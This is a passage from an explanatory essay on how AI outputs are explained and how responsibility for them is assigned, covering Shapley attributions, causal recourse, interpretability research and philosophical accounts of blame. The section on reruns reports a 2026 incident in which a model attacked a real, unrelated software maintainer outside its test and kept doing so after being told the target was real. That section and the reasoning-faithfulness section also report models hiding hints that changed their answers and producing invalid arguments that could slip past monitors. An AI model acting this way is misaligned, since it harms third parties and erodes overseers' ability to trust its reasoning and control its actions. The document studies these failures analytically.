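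A cause of the score also need not be a cause of whatever the score predicts. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test, against the doctor's instructions. In their example the patient's blood glucose is, apart from some random noise,

Glucose = 85 + 0.4 × (grams of carbohydrate at breakfast) + 40 if the patient has diabetes

A patient with a blood glucose reading of 130 after eating 100 grams of carbohydrate at breakfast is probably healthy, since a healthy patient would show about 125 and a diabetic one about 165. After 20 grams, the expected readings are 93 and 133, so the same reading suggests diabetes. A good model therefore lowers its estimate of the probability of diabetes when breakfast was large, and ordinary Shapley values give carbohydrate a negative effect. A careless reader of a chart of these values would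 conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

Breakfast doesn't protect against diabetes, and eating less of it wouldn't have changed the prediction. Eating less would also have lowered the patient's glucose reading, and in this example the effects of the two changes on the prediction cancel out exactly. The attribution describes how the prediction changes when the recorded carbohydrate changes and the recorded glucose stays the same, but changing what the patient actually ate would change both.

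Martin and Haufe correct this by treating the other features as set by intervention rather than as observed. When they assess carbohydrate, this removes glucose's link to breakfast and to diabetes, and carbohydrate gets a score of zero. The correction requires knowing that breakfast and diabetes both affect glucose, and they argue that one can't in general learn this from the data alone.

### Causal versions of Shapley values

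Their method is about what predicts the disease. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, deal with what led to the model's output. As the calculation adds features one by one, it has to put something in place of the features it hasn't added yet, and the versions of the Shapley value differ in what they put there:

- Standard (or marginal) values draw the missing features from the whole population, whatever the known ones are.
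- Conditional values draw them from people who resemble the applicant in the known features.
- Causal values use what would follow if someone set the known features to the applicant's values.

Suppose that people who earn 40 thousand miss one more payment, on average, than people who earn 50 thousand, because money is tighter. If we set income to 40 thousand first, the score falls by 20 points directly and by 40 through the extra missed payment, then by another 40 when we set her actual record. If we set the record first, the score falls by 80, then by 20 when we set income, since missing payments doesn't lower anyone's income. Averaging the two orders gives −40 for income and −60 for missed payments, compared with −20 and −80 in the standard version. Conditional values would be wrong here, because two missed payments are evidence of a low income but don't cause it.

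Heskes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature and ignores the season. Standard values give the same explanation for two days at 13 degrees, one in autumn and one in winter, though 13 degrees is warm for winter. Causal values give the season some of the credit because it affects the temperature. Another variant gives the root cause all the credit for its indirect effect. In the loan case, this would mean −60 for income and −40 for missed payments. Heskes and colleagues cite theories that people tend to blame the root cause in a chain of events, so this variant may be closer to how people ordinarily judge.

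*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a dispute about whether a feature should get credit for an influence that runs only through other features. Conditional values, which give this credit, require further modelling of how the features are related. Standard values, which do not, require running the model on combinations that may not occur in reality, such as a very low income with a very large mortgage. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither is right in general and that the choice should depend on the purpose. That seems right for responsibility too. Standard values show whether the lender's formula penalises low income, but whether the applicant's low income led to her refusal also depends on how it affected the other features.

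One could extend the diagram to the bureau in the same way. If root causes get all the credit, the 80 points for missed payments split into 40 for the payment she missed and 40 for the bureau's error. But whoever draws that diagram must already know about the error.

### From changed inputs to actions

Applicants also use explanations to decide what to do next, and researchers call a way of reversing an unfavourable decision "recourse". *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) shows that ordinary counterfactual explanations can be poor advice. In its example, a lender requires salary plus five times savings to reach $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. A counterfactual explanation would suggest a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000.

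But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so a rise also increases their savings. Karimi and colleagues work out the effect in three steps:

1. They use the applicant's actual figures to find what is particular to this person. Thirty percent of $75,000 is $22,500, so the applicant has $2,500 more than the rule predicts.
2. They set the salary to a new value, say $85,000.
3. They recalculate everything that depends on it. Savings become $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000, and the total is $85,000 + $140,000 = $225,000.

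So a rise of $10,000 is enough, rather than the $25,000 given in the counterfactual explanation. Causal recourse means searching for the least demanding action that would reverse the decision when its consequences are worked out in this way.

Ignoring consequences can also produce advice that fails. In another of their examples, farmers move a rice paddy uphill because a model predicts a better yield at higher altitude, but the air there is colder, so the predicted yield may not improve.

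Karimi and colleagues also tried their method on German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. For one 32-year-old man, the older method's advice amounted to waiting six years, while theirs was to wait one year and borrow $800 less. Across 50 refused applicants, following the older advice took on average 39% more effort with one type of model and 65% more with another. These figures depend on a causal diagram they assumed, equations they fitted to the data, and a measure of effort that weighs years of waiting against dollars. According to the survey *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), later work proved that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model. A version that needs only the diagram can offer recourse with high probability.

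For our applicant, a causal model that included the bureau would add a useful action, disputing the false entry. That would raise her score to 640, and she would then need to earn only 5 thousand more. But recourse covers only what she could do, so a search over her actions would not find that the lender could have approved her by returning to its cutoff of 620 once the record was corrected.

### Explainers that disagree

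The examples so far apply explanation methods to a formula that anyone can check. On real models, the methods often contradict one another. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 21 had often seen explanations of the same prediction disagree. One data scientist had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

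Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. One was COMPAS, a set of records about criminal defendants and their risk of reoffending. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. The researchers also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the answers, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

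Results from 2026 are similar. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME explanations of credit-risk models. The two methods' top ten features had eight in common but in a different order, and home ownership ranked first under LIME but eleventh under SHAP. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) grouped people's ages into bands without changing the classifier. The SHAP value for age changed substantially for between 45% and 94% of individuals while their predicted class stayed the same. The ranking of the features hardly changed, so rankings may be safer to rely on than amounts, at least within one method. Patel also found that LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP across repeated runs.

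Agreement between attribution methods doesn't prove that they are correct. *XALIGN* (2026) reports a feature in the German Credit data on which three attribution methods agreed but a rule-based explanation indicated the opposite.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that methods often disagree because they measure different things, and that a disagreement is meaningful only when the methods explain the same output and use the same baseline and treatment of missing features. The table of Shapley values for the loan supports this, since all three rows are correct. The differences are no problem for an engineer who knows what each row measures, but they can cause trouble in a dispute, because the lender can present the third row and the applicant the second, and both will have calculated correctly.

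Explanations can also differ because of the choice of model. Bordt and colleagues trained two types of model on the same diabetes data. The models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ considerably even where the predictions matched. On the German Credit dataset, fewer than half of the counterfactual explanations that worked for one model also worked for another that had reached the same decision. A lender using the other model could therefore refuse the same person but give her different advice.

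### Explainers with an interest in the result

Bordt and colleagues distinguish between cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own model, and adversarial ones, where whoever gives the explanation stands to lose from it. A bank explaining why it refused a loan is in an adversarial setting, because the applicant might use the explanation to contest the decision.

They argue that the bank can pick a convenient explanation without making a false statement. The bank chooses the model, the explanation method, its settings and the reference data, all of which affect the explanation, and a complicated model has no unique true explanation to compare the result with. On the German Credit dataset, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant. They also argue that an outside examiner could catch a bank whose explanations had nothing to do with its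 model only by running the model, and that an examiner who can do that would do better to ignore the explanations and test the decisions for discrimination directly.

I find no good answer to this as far as examiners are concerned.

The applicant, by contrast, can't run the model, and she may learn of a false entry in her record even from a self-serving explanation.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a model that classified the defendants in the COMPAS data by race alone. To deceive the explanation methods, they disguised it so that it did not use race on the artificial inputs those methods rely on. LIME then ranked an irrelevant feature first for every defendant in the test set, and SHAP did so for 84% of them. The version built to fool LIME made the same decisions as the undisguised model for every defendant, but the version built to fool SHAP did so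 for only 91%. The tests used the standard versions of LIME and SHAP at the time. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated the attack and tested a check called AXE, which rated the correct explanation above the false ones every time. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one well-known attack.

A lender can also mislead people without tampering with anything. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical lender, Bob, who refuses Alice a loan. He tells her that she would have got it with a higher income and two more years of work. This is true, but she would also have got it if she had been a man. Bob had said that he preferred explanations with the fewest changes, so he should have given her the one about being a man, which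 changes one thing instead of two.

Hinns and colleagues count an explanation as cherry-picked if the provider had a better one by its own criterion. Using census data, they tested whether an auditor could detect this when a provider hid every explanation that involved sex or family status. When the provider claimed to be minimising the number of changes, an auditor who checked ten cases found no cherry-picked explanations, and one who checked 100 found eight. Random variation also made the hiding harder to detect. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the dishonest provider's explanations had fewer changes on average than the honest provider's. A provider can also look at all the candidate explanations before announcing a criterion that favours the one it prefers.

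### Proofs, fixed procedures and readable models

Because detection works so badly, Hinns and colleagues recommend reproducible and standardised procedures, which leave the provider fewer choices. Yadav and colleagues' ExpProof uses cryptography to enforce a similar restriction. The bank commits in advance to one model, and each explanation comes with a proof that the bank calculated it from that model by the agreed method. The customer can check the proof without seeing the model. In tests on small neural networks, a proof for standard LIME took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that ExpProof can't stop a bank from training a model so that its explanations mislead. It would also certify an explanation of our applicant's score that treated the bureau's error as her own missed payment.

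*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This would reduce some confusion, but methods can agree and still be wrong, and a bank could cite their agreement to defend a misleading explanation.

The more radical remedy is to use models that people can read without a separate explanation method, such as short lists of rules or weighted sums like the loan formula. Bordt and colleagues conclude that a regulator who wants to leave the deployer no discretion has to forbid black boxes and require these or similarly constrained models. They expected readable models to be harder to manipulate but knew of no research that had tested this in an adversarial setting. Part of the reason to expect it comes from Hinns and colleagues, who point out that a simple model can't produce just any pattern of explanations. If a lender with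 a formula like ours told one applicant that they needed an income of 65 thousand and another with an identical record that they needed 80 thousand, the two could compare their explanations and know that something was wrong.

Readable models have drawbacks too. Krishna and colleagues note that complex models are often more accurate, and a less accurate model also harms people, by refusing loans to some who would have repaid them. People can also read a model's weights and still not know what they mean. Martin and Haufe point out that even a linear model will give weight to features like breakfast, which help the prediction but have no connection to the outcome.

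The loan formula is as readable as a model can be, and the applicant could use it to work out how much the false entry lowered her score. But she would have to learn from another source that the threshold had been raised and that the officer could override the decision.

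## Can a model's internals, its training data or a rerun show why it gave an output?

An explanation based on inputs leaves out what happens between the inputs and the output, and how the model came to work as it does. This hardly matters for the loan formula, which anyone can read. But a large language model contains billions of numbers, all set by an automatic training process rather than chosen by engineers. Investigators can use four other kinds of evidence to find out why such a model gave a harmful output, and these tend to point to different parties as responsible.

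| Evidence | What the investigator needs | Party it can point to |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the model's internal activity | The model's parameters | The developer, who trained it |
| Tracing an output to training examples | The parameters and the training data | The data supplier, or the developer who selected the data |
| Reading the model's stated reasoning | A log of the run | Whoever wrote the instructions or documents that the model relied on |
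| Rerunning the case with one fact changed | A copy of the model and a record of the case | Whoever controlled that fact, often the deployer |

Outsiders can change a model's internals only if the developer publishes the parameters or gives them access, and few developers publish their training data. So developers control most of the evidence that is most likely to implicate them.

### Changing the activity inside a model

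When a neural network processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use. In activation patching, a researcher copies some activations from one run into another and measures how the output changes.

Take the prompts "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and "the capital of the state containing Oakland is". A good model answers "Austin" to one and "Sacramento" to the other. The researcher measures the model's score for "Austin" minus its score for "Sacramento". With invented figures, the calculation goes like this:

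1. On the Dallas prompt, the difference is +4.
2. On the Oakland prompt, it is −4.
3. The researcher runs the Oakland prompt again, but with one group of activations copied from the Dallas run. The difference is now +2.

The copied activations moved the result by 6 out of a possible 8, so they restored 75% of the preference for "Austin".

Putting Dallas activations into the Oakland run tests whether they are enough to produce "Austin", while putting Oakland activations into the Dallas run tests whether "Austin" depended on the Dallas activations they replace. If two groups of activations each carry the information, either may be enough to produce the answer, so removing only one may not change it. This is overdetermination within the network, and a researcher who only removes one group at a time will miss it.

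Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did a similar experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. They suppressed the activity that represented Texas and turned on the activity that represented California, without changing the Dallas prompt. The model answered "Sacramento".

Patching shows that a part of the network matters, but not what it computes. To find that out, researchers propose a simple causal model and test whether the network behaves as if it were following that model's steps. They call this causal abstraction, and usually test for it with interchange interventions.

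Suppose a neural network has learned to reproduce the loan formula, and a researcher proposes that one group of its neurons holds the penalty for missed payments. Our applicant, with an income of 40 thousand and two recorded missed payments, scores 600. Another applicant, with an income of 60 thousand and a clean record, scores 720. The researcher runs the network on our applicant but replaces that group's activations with those from the other applicant's run. If the proposal is right, the network should now give her 680, the score for someone with an income of 40 thousand and a clean record. If the group also carried information about income, the score would be different. The researcher repeats this for many pairs of applicants. The share of swaps that give the predicted score is called the interchange intervention accuracy, and its maximum is 1.

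A test like this could matter in a discrimination case. A lender's network may represent race internally even if race isn't an input, because other inputs reveal it. Swapping that representation between applicants would show whether the network's scores depend on it.

### A diagnosis traced inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

Both methods require the researcher to know roughly where to look. Attribution graphs help with the search. Feature attribution divides a score among the inputs, whereas an attribution graph maps the steps in between. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method on a small language model, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in these steps:

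1. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the first. In place of neurons, which they regarded as typically mixing unrelated functions, it has 30 million "features", and many of these correspond to something a person can name, such as a disease or a city.
2. For a particular prompt, they added correction terms wherever the imitation differed from the original. Nobody can interpret these terms, but they show how much the explanation leaves out.
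3. They calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the output, and discarded the weak connections.
4. They grouped related features by hand and labelled the groups.
5. They went back to the original model, suppressed a group, and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

In their medical example, the prompt describes a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant. She has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The model has to name the one other symptom a doctor should ask about, and it answers "visual disturbances".

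That is a sensible question, because the case suggests preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy that can affect sight. The prompt never mentions preeclampsia, but in the graph the features for her pregnancy and symptoms activate features for it. These then activate features for its other signs, including visual disturbances and protein in the urine. Pregnancy contributes most to the preeclampsia features, followed by blood pressure. A weaker path leads to features for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts.

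When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia features in the original model, its most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of the gallbladder and bile duct disorders. This is good evidence that the preeclampsia features were a cause of the original answer. It's also much more informative than a feature attribution, which would show only that pregnancy and blood pressure mattered.

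Now suppose the model had failed to ask about the patient's sight and she had come to harm. A graph might show that the preeclampsia features stayed inactive even though the prompt gave her blood pressure. That would suggest a weakness in the model, and so that the developer was responsible. Or somebody might have left her pregnancy out of the notes, and the features might become active once an investigator added it. That would suggest that whoever prepared the notes was responsible.

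Investigators can't count on getting such a clear answer. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They chose textbook symptoms with an obvious diagnosis for their medical cases. In another of these, a man has fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model asks about chest pain. The researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model was using chest pain to distinguish between two heart conditions.

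The check in step 5 also has weaknesses. For some features, the researchers' method of intervening guarantees that the effects will match the graph, so the match proves nothing. They therefore rely mostly on changes in the final output. In some experiments they had to push features far beyond their normal strength to get an effect, which they took as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. A party relying on this kind of evidence should have to disclose how far beyond normal strength it pushed the features.

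### Tracing an output to the training data

If a model learned something false or harmful, training data attribution can help find where it learned it. This method estimates how an output would have differed if certain examples had not been in the training data. The direct test is to retrain the model without those examples, but doing this for every example is far too expensive for a large model. Researchers therefore use approximations, the best known of which are influence functions.

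Suppose a hospital's model predicts a patient's length of stay by averaging five past records: 2, 3, 3, 4 and 13 days. It predicts 5 days, but the 13 is a clerk's typing error. An influence function measures how fast the prediction changes as one record loses weight. Giving the 13-day record 1% less weight lowers the prediction by about 0.016 days, so removing the record should lower it by about 1.6 days, to 3.4. Retraining on the other four records gives an average of 3, a fall of 2 days. The estimate has the right sign and roughly the right size, but it is too low because it assumes the prediction keeps falling at the same rate as the record loses more weight.

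For a neural network, the calculation also has to estimate how all the other parameters would readjust, which requires further approximations. Researchers check the resulting influence estimates by training many copies of a small model on random subsets of the data, using the estimates to predict each copy's output, and measuring how closely the predictions follow the real outputs.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) states that in large-scale settings, existing methods' estimates of the effects of training data often correlate only weakly with the results of retraining. The paper's own method came close to the true effects in its tests, but it requires a training run that somebody can reproduce exactly, because it differentiates through the whole training process. That is realistic for a hospital that adapts a small model to its own records, but for the largest models, only the developer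 could attempt it.

Model size also affects which training passages influence an output. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) estimated the influence of training passages on the outputs of models with up to 52 billion parameters. In smaller models, the most influential passages often shared words with the prompt, while in the largest they were more often related to it by theme. The influence was also spread over many passages, so an investigator is unlikely to be able to trace a typical output to one document and its supplier.

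A passage that contains a false claim may not be what caused the model to repeat it. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang et al., 2024) compared influence estimates with an ordinary text search. The search was better at finding passages that stated a given fact, but the influence method was better at finding passages that made the model more likely to produce it. A publisher whose website contains the error could reasonably reply that the model would have made the same mistake without the site. Attribution works best for a large, distinct block of data that one party chose to include, because someone can then train a model with and without it.

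### Asking the model for its reasons

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This written reasoning is by far the easiest evidence to collect, but it is also easy to trust too much because it reads like testimony.

To test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what caused its answer, researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours one option, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model changes its answer to C, the hint very probably caused the change. The researchers then check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

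Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used six kinds of hint to test whether models mention a hint that changes their answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The researchers also trained models in settings that rewarded following a hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to follow the hint nearly always, but in most of these settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

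A lender could run into the same problem. Suppose a branch manager leaves a note in the loan file saying that the applicant will probably be refused, and the model follows the note but its written reasoning mentions only her income. Anyone who relies on that reasoning will look at her finances and overlook the manager. Rerunning the case without the note would show its effect.

Internal evidence can sometimes also expose the omission. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a calculation it could not do and told it that the user had got 4. The model's written working looked like an ordinary calculation, but the attribution graph showed that it had worked backwards from the 4 to an intermediate figure that would lead to it.

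Written reasoning can still be useful evidence despite the hint experiments. A model can use a simple hint without writing about it, but a long task may be impossible without written intermediate steps. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that models revealed much more when the task was hard enough to require written work. Anyone assigning responsibility therefore has good reason to investigate a cause that appears in the reasoning, but one the model left out may still have decided the output.

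### Rerunning a case with one fact changed

An incident from 2026 shows how much a rerun can add to the reasons a model gives. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI agents can break into computer systems. The agents were supposed to attack only a simulated network. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 instead tried to get malicious code into a real software project, whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

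During the attack, the model had described the maintainer as a simulated character. If that mistake explained the attack, correcting it should have prevented the attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before a key step and added up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a separate program with no internet access made up the results of the model's actions. In parallel, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

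After about four additions, the model wrote in most samples that the attack was outside the task and would harm a real person. But it kept attacking, and with all 16 additions it attacked in every sample. When the researchers then added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The rerun shows that telling the model the truth about the maintainer was not enough to stop the attack. The mistake may still have contributed, because even after the correction the model sometimes went on describing the maintainer as simulated while it worked.

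The researchers' own explanation is that the models engaged in a form of "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that appeared in the models' answers about the maintainer. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although human programmers who use such assistants keep these files too. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 also made more invalid arguments than less capable models from the same developer, so a lack of ability is an unlikely cause.

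When models went through with the attack, their stated reasoning explicitly considered harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, an automated monitor that Anthropic uses would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident, because the model's bad arguments made its actions look justified.

These reruns are limited evidence. Three attacks in 25 samples are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Audita's guarantees also assume an exact replay, whereas here the model resumed from an edited summary in a simulated environment. Models sometimes notice that an environment is simulated, and the researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it noticed so often. But the large difference between informing the model and forbidding the attack is hard to attribute to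 chance, or to the simulation, since both versions used the same set-up.

### Can several internal explanations fit the same behaviour?

Reruns compare outcomes, so they show little about the mechanism. Searching inside the network for the real mechanism might not settle a dispute either, because there may be many equally good candidates.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for every possible explanation of a network small enough to search completely. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check for "the first but not the second" and for "the second but not the first", and accept either.

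Researchers often start by looking for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then work out what its neurons do. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. On average, each had 535.8 interpretations that were consistent with its activity, about 45,500 in all. They also started from two proposed algorithms and used interchange interventions to look for them in the network. They found both, in a total of 159 places, all with perfect accuracy.

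As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one, and choosing the simplest interpretation did not narrow them to one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, which is some reason to hope that general-purpose models, which are trained on many tasks, have fewer competing interpretations.

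*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result. Causal abstraction needs a rule for translating between the network's activations and the steps of the proposed algorithm. If that rule can be arbitrarily complicated, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. In one experiment, language models with random parameters reached perfect interchange accuracy even though they could not do the task at all, so the accuracy came from the translation rule.

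Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear rules, which amount to weighted sums of the activations. Sutter and colleagues argue that nothing in the definition of causal abstraction justifies this restriction, and that without it researchers have no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives the restriction some support by reporting that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. Small networks trained on simple tasks do contain such representations, however, so the restriction rests on a reasonable assumption about how language models work that could turn out to be wrong.

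Méloux and colleagues consider a more practical reply, that an explanation doesn't have to be unique as long as it lets people predict and control the model. They also suggest stricter tests, such as whether an explanation accounts for the parts of the network it leaves out. They accept that their networks were toy models, but think anyone who believes the problem disappears in large models should have to show why. They still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

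The problem persists in more recent work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes circuits as the framework attracting growing interest but notes that there are others. In the 1990s, for example, researchers described some networks as machines that move between a limited number of states as they read a sentence. So investigators choose a framework before they choose an explanation within it.

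The practical reply works for engineers, who can use whichever explanation helps them fix the model. It is less helpful in a dispute, where the developer's expert could present one perfect circuit and the claimant's expert another, much as the lender and the bureau could each draw a causal model that suited them. Here too, the safest findings are the ones that don't depend on which explanation is chosen. For example, the finding that suppressing certain activations changed the answer from visual disturbances to decreased appetite stays true whichever algorithm one thinks the model was using. The claim that the model diagnosed preeclampsia is an interpretation, though a well-supported one in that case.

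### From a cause in the network to somebody's choice

Even a unique and fully correct internal explanation would not show who was responsible for the harm. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia features, which no doctor, hospital or developer would have had reason to do for that patient. The experiment identifies a cause of the answer, but not an alternative that somebody should have chosen. To link the explanation to a person or organization, an investigator has to find a decision about training, configuration or use that, if made differently, would have changed what happened in the network, and then show that the different decision would also have changed the outcome.

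The AISI incident allows some of these comparisons:

| What changes | Who controlled it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The model learns that the target is real and unrelated | AISI | It still attacks in every sample |
| The model also gets an explicit order not to attack | AISI | It attacks in 3 of 25 samples |
| A later version, Mythos 5.1, replaces Mythos 5 | Anthropic | In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, attempted attacks fall from 60% to 0.3% |
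| The test has no internet access | AISI | The model cannot reach a real person |

The last row needs no experiment and doesn't depend on anything inside the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately left internet access on and had run the model without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Järviniemi and colleagues also kept such safeguards off in their reruns, so their results can't show whether the safeguards would have stopped the attack. According to Cyber Daily, AISI also said that it had set up the tasks incorrectly, with no apparent solution, and that this pushed the models towards more transgressive methods.

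The third row seems to show that Anthropic is responsible, since the next version of its model hardly ever attacked in the same scenarios. But Anthropic's newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from that. They suspect that training which rewards finishing tasks produced the behaviour. Testing this would require retraining the model with different rewards, and they had neither the details of the training nor the means to do it. The evidence is therefore weakest on whether a decision by the developer caused the behaviour.

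The same kind of behaviour can also have a different cause outside the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models got into real third-party systems. The test instructions said that the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. AISI had decided to allow access and could be asked to justify that decision. Nobody had made such a decision in the four other cases, so an investigator would look for whoever should have checked the connection. Examining the model's activations would not show whether the connection was deliberate or accidental.

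It also would not show what anyone could have expected. An explicit prohibition would probably have prevented the AISI attack, so its absence is a strong candidate for a but-for cause. But according to Cyber Daily, AISI said it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

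## Does finding the cause afterwards make anyone responsible for an output nobody foresaw?

AISI said, in effect, that it could not have foreseen the problem. People often give this excuse, and it is often valid. Nobody blames a hotel guest who causes a short circuit by turning on the light, because the guest could not have known it would happen. The investigators later learned a good deal about what would have stopped the model's attack, but AISI did not have those findings when it set up the test.

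### Matthias's argument

Matthias argued that learning machines make this excuse available to everyone involved. The argument goes like this:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot know in advance what it will do.
3. They do not have enough control over it either.
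4. So nobody is responsible for what the machine does.

Matthias adds that society will go on using these machines because simpler ones cannot do the same work, and that the gap will therefore keep growing.

An explanation could affect premise 2 because it supplies knowledge. It could affect premise 3 only if somebody has it in time to stop the output.

Matthias gives the example of a lift in an office tower that learns from the building's traffic. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will eventually minimise average waiting times, but could not have predicted this wait. The wait was not an overlooked defect either, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors.

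The operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for what it does when it works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. This rule doesn't work for a machine that learns, because nobody can write a manual for behaviour it has yet to learn.

Two of Matthias's footnotes weaken the argument. In one, Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but sets this aside as "a different point". In the other, Matthias dismisses a statistic that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, because it does not guarantee that a lift will make no errors. But we don't usually need that kind of certainty about outcomes to blame someone. We blame drunk drivers for taking a risk, even though they cannot predict whether they will hit a pedestrian, or which one. Premise 2 is true if it means nobody can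 predict the particular output, but blame often requires only that someone could foresee the risk.

Matthias's further claim that nobody can look at the information stored in a neural network is no longer quite true, as the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku's preeclampsia features showed. But specialists had to do a lot of work on those experiments after the model had answered, so the experiments would not have helped a doctor deciding whether to rely on the answer.

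### Control, cause and belief

In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers sets out three conditions for being responsible for an outcome. They are meant for AI systems that take their own responsibility into account when they act, but they work for people too:

- **Control:** the agent had control over the action.
- **Causal:** the action caused the outcome.
- **Epistemic** (to do with knowledge): the agent believed that acting differently would have let them avoid being responsible.

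An explanation produced after the harm can show that the causal condition holds, but it can't change what the agent believed when they acted, which the epistemic condition depends on.

The epistemic condition is circular as stated because it uses the word "responsible", and earlier accounts specified it in different ways. Braham and van Hees asked whether the agent could have made it less likely that their own action would cause the outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner asked whether the agent could have made the outcome itself less likely. The two tests usually give the same answer, but Beckers describes a case where they differ.

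Two assassins each control a switch on a bomb, which explodes if either switch is on. The second assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that the first will turn on his switch. He turns on his own, which makes the explosion certain. But one of the bomb's detonators works only if the first switch is on and the second is off, so leaving his switch off would have had a 60% chance of being a cause of an explosion, while turning it on had only a 40% chance. On Braham and van Hees's account, he is not responsible because he chose the action less likely to be a cause, which is absurd. Beckers concludes that the probability of the outcome must take priority over the probability of causing it.

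It cannot be all that matters, though. Each member of a ten-person firing squad may be sure that the prisoner will die whether or not they shoot. None of them can make the death less likely, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's condition implies that none of them is responsible. Beckers therefore counts an agent as meeting the epistemic condition in either of two situations:

- They could have made the outcome less likely.
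- They could have made it less likely that they would cause the outcome, without making the outcome itself more likely.

As in the firing squad case, a lender might use three models from different suppliers and refuse an applicant if any one of them rejects her. Each supplier might expect the other two models to reject her anyway. On Beckers's account, a supplier can't escape responsibility by saying that the other models would have rejected her.

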